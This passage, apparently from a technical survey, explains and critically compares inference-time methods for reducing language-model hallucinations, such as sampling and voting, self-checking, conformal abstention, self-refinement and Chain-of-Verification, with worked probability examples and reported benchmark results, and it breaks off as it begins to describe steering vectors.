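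The researchers also tried giving more weight to outputs that the model had scored as more probable. With the scores adjusted for length, this reached 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the probabilities of the different outputs were nearly equal. The number of times an answer came up was therefore more informative than the model's score for any one output.

The gains were smaller on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. A yes-or-no question from another test was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The greedy answer was yes. Two sampled answers reached the correct answer, no, by comparing it with Albany, New York, but one of them included slightly wrong population figures.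 The vote applies only to the final answer, so the text leading up to it can still contain hallucinations.

### When the most frequent answer is right

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, and that each of five independent samples is right with probability $p$. The majority is right if at least three samples are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k} = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

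For $p = 0.6$, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. For $p = 0.4$, it is right 31.7% of the time. Voting picks the model's more common answer more often than a single sample would, and the effect grows with more samples. With 40 samples and a coin toss to settle ties, the two figures become about 90% and 10%.

A 40% chance per sample can still be enough if there are more than two possible answers, because the right answer needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. Say a model names the right director of an institute 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six wrong names, each with a 10% chance. Five samples contain three or more right votes 31.7% of the time, as before, but two right votes are now often enough, because the three wrong votes rarely all go to the same name. With ties broken at random, the right name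 wins 59.6% of the time. With 40 samples, the right name gets 16 votes on average and each wrong name gets four, and the right name wins about 99% of the time.

These calculations apply to one question at a time, so a model's average accuracy on a test is not enough to predict how much voting will help. If a model averages 60% because it has a 60% chance of getting each question right, voting helps. If it always gets the same six questions in ten right and repeats one wrong answer for each of the other four, its accuracy stays at 60% however many samples one takes. Real models fall somewhere in between, and researchers have found wrong answers that recur in every sample and cases where voting lowers accuracy.

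### Choosing among answers in free text

Counting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but hard for biographies, because two sampled biographies will almost never match word for word.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sampled eight answers, put them all into one prompt, and instructed the model to select the most consistent one. If a question asks for a list of names, the sampled lists may all differ, but the model can pick the one whose names recur most often in the others. On mathematics problems, where identical answers can also be counted, the model's selection and counting did about equally well (90.2% and 90.4% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L).

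The factuality test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Universal Self-Consistency raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5, as measured by a trained classifier. Picking one of the eight samples at random gave 62.9% and 80.6%, so most of the gain came from selecting among the samples.

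Selecting from 16 samples instead of eight lowered accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because the prompt had become long and language models count imperfectly. The method returns one of the samples unchanged, so if every sample contains an error, the chosen answer does too.

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, select one sentence at a time instead. Their program, called Sample & Select, draws five candidates for the next sentence and gives each a score for how many of its words also occur in the others. If candidate $s_i$ consists of the words $w_i^1, \ldots, w_i^{m_i}$, its score among $n$ candidates is

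$$\text{score}(s_i) = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[w_i^j \in s_k].$$

A name that appears in only one candidate lowers that candidate's average. The program gives a score of zero to fragments without a subject and a verb, adds the best sentence to the text, and draws the next five candidates as continuations of that text. Word overlap takes almost no time to compute, but it is a crude measure of agreement, because "Weil was director" and "Weil was never director" share almost all their words.

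The experiments used news summaries, so they measured faithfulness to an article. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, Sample & Select raised an automatic faithfulness score for Llama 2 from 0.447 with greedy decoding to 0.619. The score was only 0.510 when the program first generated whole summaries and then chose sentences from them, so that later candidates did not build on the sentences already chosen. A different automatic measure, based on questions and answers, rose much less, from 0.595 to 0.642. People who read summaries of 50 articles found unsupported content in 4.6% of the sentences from Sample & Select and 8.5% of those from beam search, a standard method that keeps several likely continuations and returns the most probable. For BBC articles from the XSum collection, the difference was smaller (6.1% against 7.7%), and the shares of sentences with no error were almost equal.

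### Combining the samples token by token

*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that writes a new answer with all the samples as references, instead of selecting from existing text.

1. The program samples $k$ answers $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ to the prompt $x$.
2. For each sample, it builds a new input consisting of the prompt, the sample, and the prompt again with a request to answer once more.
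3. It runs the model on all $k$ inputs in parallel. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and takes the token with the highest total.
5. It appends that token to all $k$ inputs and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

With $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, the choice in step 4 is

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, [x; r_j; x]).$$

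The method relies on language models' tendency to repeat what is in their prompt. If most of the sampled biographies of Harry Potter give his birth month as July, most runs will favour "July" at that point in the sentence.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so this differs from a vote. Suppose two of three runs give "July" 60% and "May" 30%, while the third gives "July" 1% and "May" 30%. The products are 0.0036 for "July" and 0.027 for "May", so "May" wins even though "July" is more probable in two of the three runs. A single run that gives a token a very low probability can therefore block it. Like context-aware decoding, the method needs token probabilities.

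Cheng and colleagues tested six open models with greedy decoding as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. The abstract gives gains of 11.2, 15.4 and 8.5 points on three benchmarks, but each is the best result among the six models.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Mean gain, in points | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness multiplied by informativeness | 7.1 | 3.7 (Mistral2), 11.2 (LLaMA3) |
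| Biographies | Share of listed achievements that are correct | 8.3 | 1.1 (LLaMA2), 15.4 (LLaMA3) |
| LongFact | Combination of the share and the number of true facts in a long answer | 4.9 | 1.6 (LLaMA2), 8.5 (Gemma2) |

Integrative Decoding's improvement on LongFact comes mostly from stating more true facts. The number of true facts rose by about eight per answer, while the share of stated facts that were true rose by only 1.5 points on average, from around 90%. Raising both is harder than raising the share alone. With Qwen2, FSC, a competing method in which the model reasons in words about what the samples have in common, raised the share from 90.0% to 91.3% but cut the number of true facts from about 73 to about 49. Integrative Decoding reached 91.7% with about 82 true facts.

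In the same experiments, Universal Self-Consistency raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by 1.7 to 3.4 points for five of the models but lowered it by 4.4 points for LLaMA2, the oldest. How well a model selects among its answers probably depends on how well it handles a long prompt full of similar answers.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Samples can also help judge an answer the system already has. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the most common answer was right more often when a larger share of samples agreed on it. A system can therefore answer when its samples agree, and decline or remove the doubtful part when they don't.

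Declining to answer can raise reported accuracy as much as voting does, without correcting any answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Voting corrects 15 wrong answers but makes five right ones wrong, leaving 70 right and 30 wrong. Another system keeps the original answers but declines the 20 questions on which the samples disagree most, 16 of which it would have got wrong. Of the 80 answers it gives, 56 are right and 24 wrong. Both systems are 70% accurate if the second is scored only on the questions it answers. But voting gives ten more right answers than the original model, while declining gives four fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones, and leaves 20 questions unanswered.

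*SelfCheckGPT* takes the first step, which is to find the doubtful sentences. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were fully accurate. To check an article, their program samples 20 more articles on the same subject. It then asks a language model, for each sentence and each sample, whether the sample supports the sentence. With $x_i^n$ equal to 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply, the score of sentence $i$ is

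$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n,$$

and a high score marks a likely hallucination.

Manakul and colleagues measured success by average precision over all levels of recall. Their sampling method scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, compared with 87.5 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities and 73.0 for random flagging, which scored high because most sentences were inaccurate. At finding accurate sentences, it scored 67.1, compared with 27.0 for random flagging. When the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the scores rose to 93.6 for inaccurate sentences and 73.1 for accurate ones. Using the real article helped more with finding serious errors in articles that were not invented throughout, raising the score from 53.2 to 65.3.

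Checking an eight-sentence article against 20 samples takes 160 checks, which is a lot of computation for a method that only flags errors. Four samples did almost as well as 20 at ranking whole articles by accuracy. But results depend heavily on the checking model. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) reports a retest on the same articles with four samples and three small open models as checkers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong statement is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. LLaMA 3.1 reached 0.670, while Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.493 and 0.517. All three did much better on a collection of single true and false sentences, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90. Errors tend to lead to further errors, so the researchers also sampled sentences that might follow the suspect one and gave these to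 the checker. That usually helped, though on the original articles only Gemma 3 improved noticeably, to 0.583.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Comparing samples by their wording can make a confident model look unsure. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings and one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning first. A language model judges whether one answer implies another in the context of the question, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $C_i$, the semantic entropy is

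$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i).$$

The standard version computes $P(C_i)$ from token probabilities. A simpler version, which needs only the text, estimates it as the share of samples in each group and performs about as well. With ten samples and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten mean the same thing, 0.80 if they fall into groups of seven, two and one, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

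The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another random draw would have produced a different one. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant of a protein on one draw and a wrong variant on the next. The method misses errors that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time, because those answers have low entropy.

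Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers and 0.687 for a simple probe on the model's last activations. In this comparison, sampling ten answers predicted errors better than the probe did. Grouping can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, the program treated these as different answers and flagged a correct one.

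For a biography, the program splits the text into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. It then samples three new answers per question and measures the entropy of these answers and the original claim together. Regenerating each sentence instead would not work, because one version may be about the person's family and the next about their job, and the difference would look like doubt about the facts.

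Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy improves accuracy on the questions that remain after the system refuses to answer the most uncertain ones. The method doesn't correct wrong answers, although a system could use a high uncertainty score to trigger a search.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

None of these scores has a built-in threshold for how much disagreement is too much. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses labelled examples to set one, with a proven limit on a certain kind of error.

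Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to the decision to answer. In their experiments, Google's Gemini Pro produced one greedy answer and ten further samples per question. The score was the number of samples that matched the greedy answer, and the system declined if the score was below a threshold $\lambda$. To set $\lambda$, one takes $n$ questions with known answers and computes $L_n(\lambda)$, the share of them that the system would answer wrongly instead of declining. For a chosen limit $\alpha$, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

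$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, at most four may end in a wrong answer.

The proof then guarantees at most an $\alpha$ probability that the system answers a new question and gets it wrong. This limits $R_{\text{joint}}$, the number of wrong answers per question asked, but not $R_{\text{sel}}$, the error rate among the answers given. A system that answers ten questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong meets a 5% limit, even though half of its answers are wrong. The proof limits $R_{\text{joint}}$ because it needs a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into refusals, so it cannot add wrong answers. It can, however, increase $R_{\text{sel}}$ if it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

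The guarantee has three qualifications. First, the new question and the labelled ones must be exchangeable, which holds if they are random draws from the same source but may fail if users start to ask about something else. Second, the limit on the error rate holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so a system built from one particular set can exceed it (the paper also has stricter versions that hold with high probability). Third, an answer counts as wrong if the program that compares it with the reference marks it wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked that program by hand and concluded that, on a dataset with long answers, the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. Their system declined to answer less often on that dataset than one based on the model's token probabilities, while the two were about equal on short trivia answers.

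Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use repeated sampling to remove doubtful claims from an answer. GPT-4 writes a draft and splits it into claims. The program scores each claim mainly by how many of five further samples contain it, removes claims that score below a threshold, and has GPT-4 merge the rest. To set the threshold, people label the claims in $n$ drafts as supported or not. For each draft, the program finds the lowest threshold at and above which no unsupported claim survives. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 49 labelled drafts and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is the 40th smallest. The value for a new draft is equally likely to fall at any of the 50 possible ranks, so there is an 80% chance that the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every unsupported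 claim in that draft.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every claim in the trimmed answer is supported. This is stronger than a limit on the share of false claims, because a single false claim counts as a failure. The probability is again an average over questions and sets of labelled drafts. For example, suppose three quarters of requests are for biographies of famous people and the rest are for biographies of obscure people. If the trimmed text is fully supported 95% of the time for famous people but only 35% of the time for obscure people, the average is 80%. An answer with every claim removed also counts as a success, since it contains nothing false.

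On biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of texts without an unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80%. On ordinary factual questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 points. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 labelled drafts per dataset, and when they repeatedly split these into halves for calibration and testing, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

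In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about three award nominations, but kept the claims about his newspaper career, books and teaching. A reader of the filtered text is less likely to form a false belief about Valpy, but still doesn't learn when he was born. Because the filter removes claims without correcting them, its repair rate, counted by claim, is zero.

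Trimming is riskier when claims depend on each other. The guarantee applies to each claim separately, so in a chain of reasoning the filter may keep a conclusion and delete the step that justifies it. To address this, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning by defining factuality for the chain as a whole.

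## Asking the model to reconsider its own answer

A program can show the model its first answer and ask again, instead of filtering claims or voting among samples. One argument for this is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. For example, finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions may take a very long search, but testing a proposed set of values is quick. A second argument is that the earlier answer contains information the model has already done computation to produce, which self-consistency doesn't use when drawing the next sample.

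Neither argument applies easily to facts, because a model that recalls a wrong date has no list of conditions to test it against. It can only check the date against the same memory that produced it.

### Earlier answers as hints

*Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure based on the second argument and tests it on mathematics problems.

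1. The model answers the question in the ordinary way. This is the base answer.
2. The program asks again and adds a hint after the question: "The answer is near to", followed by the earlier answer.
3. If the new answer matches the previous one, the program stops and returns it. Otherwise it adds the new answer to the list of hints and asks again.

Suppose the question is how many whole eggs are in three boxes of 12 if five eggs are broken. The model adds the five instead of subtracting it and answers 41. With 41 as a hint, it answers 31. With 41 and 31 as hints, it answers 31 again, and the program returns 31 after three calls. If the model had repeated 41 on the second call, the program would have stopped and returned 41.

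The prompt also includes worked examples to teach the model how to use a hint. In one example, the question is how many trees workers planted if a grove grew from 15 trees to 21. One version has the correct hint, 6, and another has two wrong hints, 10 and 8. Both solutions repeat the hints and then calculate 21 − 15 = 6. Examples with wrong hints helped more than examples with right ones. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, accuracy on the school math problems in GSM8K was 67.0% without hints, 68.6% when the examples had only right hints, 70.2% when they had only wrong ones, and 71.6% with both kinds.

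GPT-4 improved from 94.9% to 95.5% with the same prompt, a gain of about eight of the 1,319 test questions. The abstract compares 95.5% with 92%, which is an earlier published record rather than the result without hints. GPT-4 made an average of 2.05 calls per question, and the minimum is two, so it changed its answer on the second call for at most about 5% of the questions. On MATH, a harder set, it improved from 50.4% to 53.9% with an average of 2.85 calls.

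Hints barely improved accuracy when the prompt did not lead the model to write out its reasoning. With hints, text-davinci-003 went from 15.9% to 16.0% on GSM8K.

### The claimed saving in samples

Hints can also be combined with voting. The program takes a vote over several samples, uses the winning answer as the hint for another batch, and stops when two votes in a row agree. Zheng and colleagues claim that this cuts the number of samples by 46%. On GSM8K, forty ordinary samples gave 78.1% accuracy, while batches of ten with hints gave 78.2% after an average of 2.15 rounds, or about 21.5 samples.

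The comparison leaves out how little the last 20 ordinary samples had contributed.

| Samples per question, no hints | Accuracy | Samples per question, with hints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.4% | 12.7 | 76.9% |
| 20 | 77.7% | 21.5 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 78.1% | 40.8 | 78.6% |

Twenty ordinary samples gave 77.7%, so someone willing to accept 0.4 points less could halve the number of samples without using hints. With roughly equal numbers of samples, hints add about half a point, or six or seven questions. That gain is uncertain because the difference can reverse with a simpler prompt, where 22.1 samples with hints gave 67.5% and 20 without gave 68.0%. A small benefit from hints is plausible, but the 46% figure mostly reflects accuracy having levelled off as samples were added.

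### Written feedback

A hint tells the model what it answered before, but not what might be wrong with it. In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, the model also writes a critique. One model produces a draft $y_0$ for the input $x$, then feedback $f_0$ on the draft, then a revision, for up to four rounds. Each revision uses the whole history:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t),$$

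where $M$ is the model, $p$ is the instruction to revise, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. In one example the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The feedback calls the loop slow and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and the revision uses it.

Self-revision produced large gains on tasks judged by preference or by whether the output met stated requirements. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised chat replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. On mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it usually identified nothing to revise. When an outside source identified wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than five points.

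*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides all such methods into two parts, self-evaluation and self-update. The mathematics results suggest that self-evaluation is the weak part, because the models could often fix an error once it was detected.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) targets factual errors directly by replacing the general critique with specific questions. A model asked for politicians born in New York might list Hillary Clinton. It then writes a question to check each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" After answering that she was born in Chicago, it rewrites the list without her.

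In the simplest version, the model writes and answers the check questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. The model may then copy a mistake from the draft, because models tend to repeat what is in the prompt, a tendency that Integrative Decoding also uses. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also tried answering the questions in a prompt without the draft, and answering each one in a separate prompt. The table gives the results for the open model Llama 65B when asked to list people with a given profession and birthplace.

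| Version | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Check questions answered beside the draft | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Answered together, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Each answered alone | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Hiding the draft helped, but every version also lost about a third of the right names. On biographies, the best version added a step that compares each check answer with the draft. It raised FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4 and cut the number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the two shows that right facts fell roughly from 9.3 to 8.8, while wrong ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5. That is worthwhile for most readers, although most of the improvement comes from deletion. On questions with several short answers, the method also found right answers that the draft had missed, and recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46.

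Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's greater reliability on narrow questions. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the check questions correctly, which was enough to expose many bad names. Because the two tasks differ, the gap does not measure how much information the model had stored but failed to use. Open-ended questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, and ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

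The experiments have no voting baseline with the same number of calls, so part of the gain could come from asking the model more often. On very rare facts, a system with web search still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the check may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

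### The case against revision without outside feedback

Sceptics argue that much of the reported success came from help that a real user would not have. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense after one round. The GPT-4 tests used 200 questions, so its exact losses are uncertain, but no model improved on any of the three benchmarks. Rewording the review prompt did not help either, and the mildest wording lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by half a point.

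Earlier studies reported gains on the same benchmarks because their programs compared each answer with the reference and stopped as soon as it was right. This forces the harm rate to zero, because a correct answer is never revised. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. But if the right answer is already available, there is no need to ask the model. On multiple-choice questions, the signal that an answer is wrong also rules out one option, so even random second guesses would raise accuracy.

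Another complaint is that the original prompt for one Self-Refine task, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, did not clearly require the model to include all of them. With that prompt, feedback raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement, a newer version of ChatGPT covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and Self-Refine then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

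Huang and colleagues also compared debate, in which several copies of a model read and respond to one another's answers, with a plain vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and voting reached 88.2%. They conclude that debate is better understood as an indirect form of voting than as self-correction.

Their explanation is that a well-designed first prompt should already get the best answer the model can give. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem but implies that the answer may be wrong. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones will then change some of each, and if most were right to begin with, its accuracy will fall.

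### What newer models can and cannot do

Some replies to the sceptics offer evidence that models can correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Many open models, including some without special training for long reasoning, noticed and corrected the errors within the same response. Developers can also train models to self-correct. *AhaPro* (2026) cites SCoRe, a method that does this through reinforcement learning. The same paper also cites a finding that models correct reasoning better when told where the error is.

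Neither reply shows that asking a model to look again helps it correct mistakes that haven't been pointed out. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 34 models with 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. An answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist averaging about ten items. Over five rounds without guidance, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when it was told which checklist items its answers had failed.

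In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was given the whole checklist but not told which items it had failed. Lee and colleagues infer that models can revise but cannot identify what needs revising. That is probably right, though they wrote many of the checklists from reference answers, so the items may have revealed parts of the solution. Models also stopped early, usually after three or four rounds. DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first round, and mostly checked its old answer for consistency instead of looking for a new one.

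Asking a model to reconsider works better when its answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes the logic problems mentioned at the start of this section, where a model can test its proposed values directly. The following repair and harm rates come from the paper's counts of changed answers.

| Task | Model | Repair rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy, in points |
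|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems with checkable answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | +14.1 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 11% | 8% | +3.8 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 17% | 63% | +6.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

DeepSeek's accuracy on the expert questions rose even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 13.5% of its first answers had been right. If the same rates applied to a test on which it started at 50%, its accuracy would fall by about 23 points. Since it discarded most of its right answers, its second answers resemble fresh guesses more than corrections.

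Stav and colleagues found that, across about 24 kinds of reasoning problem, revision helped more when answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. On problems that needed little reasoning and were hard to verify, such as recommending a film, revision either had no effect or made answers worse. Recalling a fact without a source seems more like recommending a film than solving a logic problem. The study did not compare revision with voting using the same amount of compute.

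*Think Twice* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies progressive hints to reasoning models by showing the model its previous final answer, without the reasoning, and asking it to answer again. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 79.7% to 82.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. QwQ-32B, another open model, rose from 80.3% to 83.1% over four rounds. Later rounds were shorter, so four rounds used about three times as many tokens as one on average. This study also lacks a voting baseline, though three full samples, enough for a vote, would have used about as many tokens as the four rounds.

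### Overriding a majority vote

A majority vote is harder to improve than a single answer, because it has already removed many of the errors that a second attempt would fix. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took the majority vote of 16 responses by three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They then collected eight more answers and replaced the vote if at least $k$ of the eight agreed on a different answer. A rescue replaces a wrong vote with the right answer, and a regression replaces a right vote with a wrong answer.

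The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so choosing better among existing answers could fix fewer than half of the errors. Fixing the rest requires new answers, and Ma and Zhang compared three sources of them.

More reasoning by the same model changed very little. With $k = 5$ it overrode 1.0% of votes and added 0.7 points of accuracy, and with $k = 7$ or 8 it never overrode a vote. These eight responses were generated without the earlier answer, so a misleading hint can't explain why so little changed.

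Results were better when the model wrote Python code to calculate the answer and a computer ran it. This produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases at $k = 5$, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions at $k = 6$. In a smaller test, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, whereas having the model predict their output led to no overrides. The overrides in that test covered only five different questions, but the result fits the idea that the benefit comes from a step outside the model. A program can still correctly execute a wrong plan, and it can't calculate facts such as a person's date of birth. For those, the outside step has to be a search, as in RARR.

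A second model produced the most rescues, 9.0 per 100 cases at $k = 5$, when it was more accurate than the first, but the first model was then hardly needed. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% alone and about 83.6% with Qwen3-30B as its helper. A vote over eight of the helper's own answers scored 84.0% without needing the first 16 responses. Less accurate helpers caused more regressions than rescues at $k = 5$ and $k = 6$.

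A stricter threshold made overrides rarer but did not reliably improve them. For the more accurate helpers, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% at $k = 7$ to 54% at $k = 8$, but the overrides at $k = 8$ came from only five different questions, too few to establish a trend.

### Wrong hints and early stopping

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has just seen. Progressive hints depend on the model resisting anchoring when the hint is wrong. In the original experiments, Zheng and colleagues tried using base answers from a prompt that was right only about 16% of the time, and the final accuracy of text-davinci-003 was 65.5%, compared with 67.0% without any hints. When they instead gave the weak prompt hints that were 67% right, its accuracy rose from 16% to 60%, evidently because the model was copying many of the hints.

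Later work finds the same effect in other settings. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), models scored 56.6% when shown a right answer with faulty reasoning and 41.4% when shown a wrong answer with sound reasoning. Hint methods that pass on the answer without the reasoning therefore keep the part that models follow most. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on a classification task from 76.3% to 68.5%. An explicit warning in the prompt removed the average loss in accuracy.

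How often a model sticks to an outdated answer varies a lot with the model and the kind of problem. On one kind of logical problem in *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the conversations in which new information had changed the right answer. On another kind it did so in 5%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini hardly ever did.

Anchoring also makes the stopping rule less reliable. The model in the earlier example gives the right name for an institute's director 40% of the time and each of six wrong names 10% of the time. Two independent samples both give the right name with probability 0.16 and the same wrong name with probability 0.06, so matching answers are right 73% of the time. If the second call includes the first answer as a hint, and the model copies the hint half the time and otherwise answers afresh, the probability of a right match becomes $0.4 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times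 0.4) = 0.28$, and that of a wrong match becomes $0.6 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.33$. Matching answers are then right only 46% of the time, barely better than a single sample. The program also stops after 61% of second calls instead of 22%, which makes the method look efficient.

*Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) describes a rule that avoids part of this problem. The model answers once with long reasoning and once without, and the program accepts the answer if the two agree. It shows the model both candidates only if they differ, with a reminder that both may be wrong. The two answers are therefore compared before the model sees any hint, though both still come from the same model.

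Answering independently of the hint does not protect against a mistake that the model makes every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) covers 38 models on tasks from a graduate economics exam, with five runs of each. A misleading detail in the question lowered accuracy but left the answers consistent from run to run. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, at least five of the eight fresh responses repeated the same wrong answer in 31% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong.

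## Changing the model's activations while it writes

Voting and hints don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Changing its activations might, because they can contain signs of the right answer even if the output never does. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) make this the main argument for internal intervention in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They point out that a model can answer a question wrongly in one context and correctly in another, so the information must sometimes be in the model. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, they trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-7B, a small open model. The probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy when writing its own answers. Part of that gap comes from the difference between the tasks, since guessing between "true" and "false"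 is right about half the time.

Internal methods also act earlier and often need less computation. An edit to the activations takes effect before the model writes a wrong name, so later sentences don't build on the mistake. Post-editing needs a search and further model calls, and voting needs several complete answers, while an activation edit often only adds a list of numbers to one the network already computes.

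### Building and applying a steering vector

Most of these methods use a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the output towards a chosen property. To build one for truthfulness, researchers collect true and false answers, run the network on each, and record the activations at a chosen layer and position. They then subtract the average for the false answers from the average for the true ones. With $h_i^+$ for the activations on $n_+$ true answers and $h_j^-$ for those on $n_-$ false answers, the vector is

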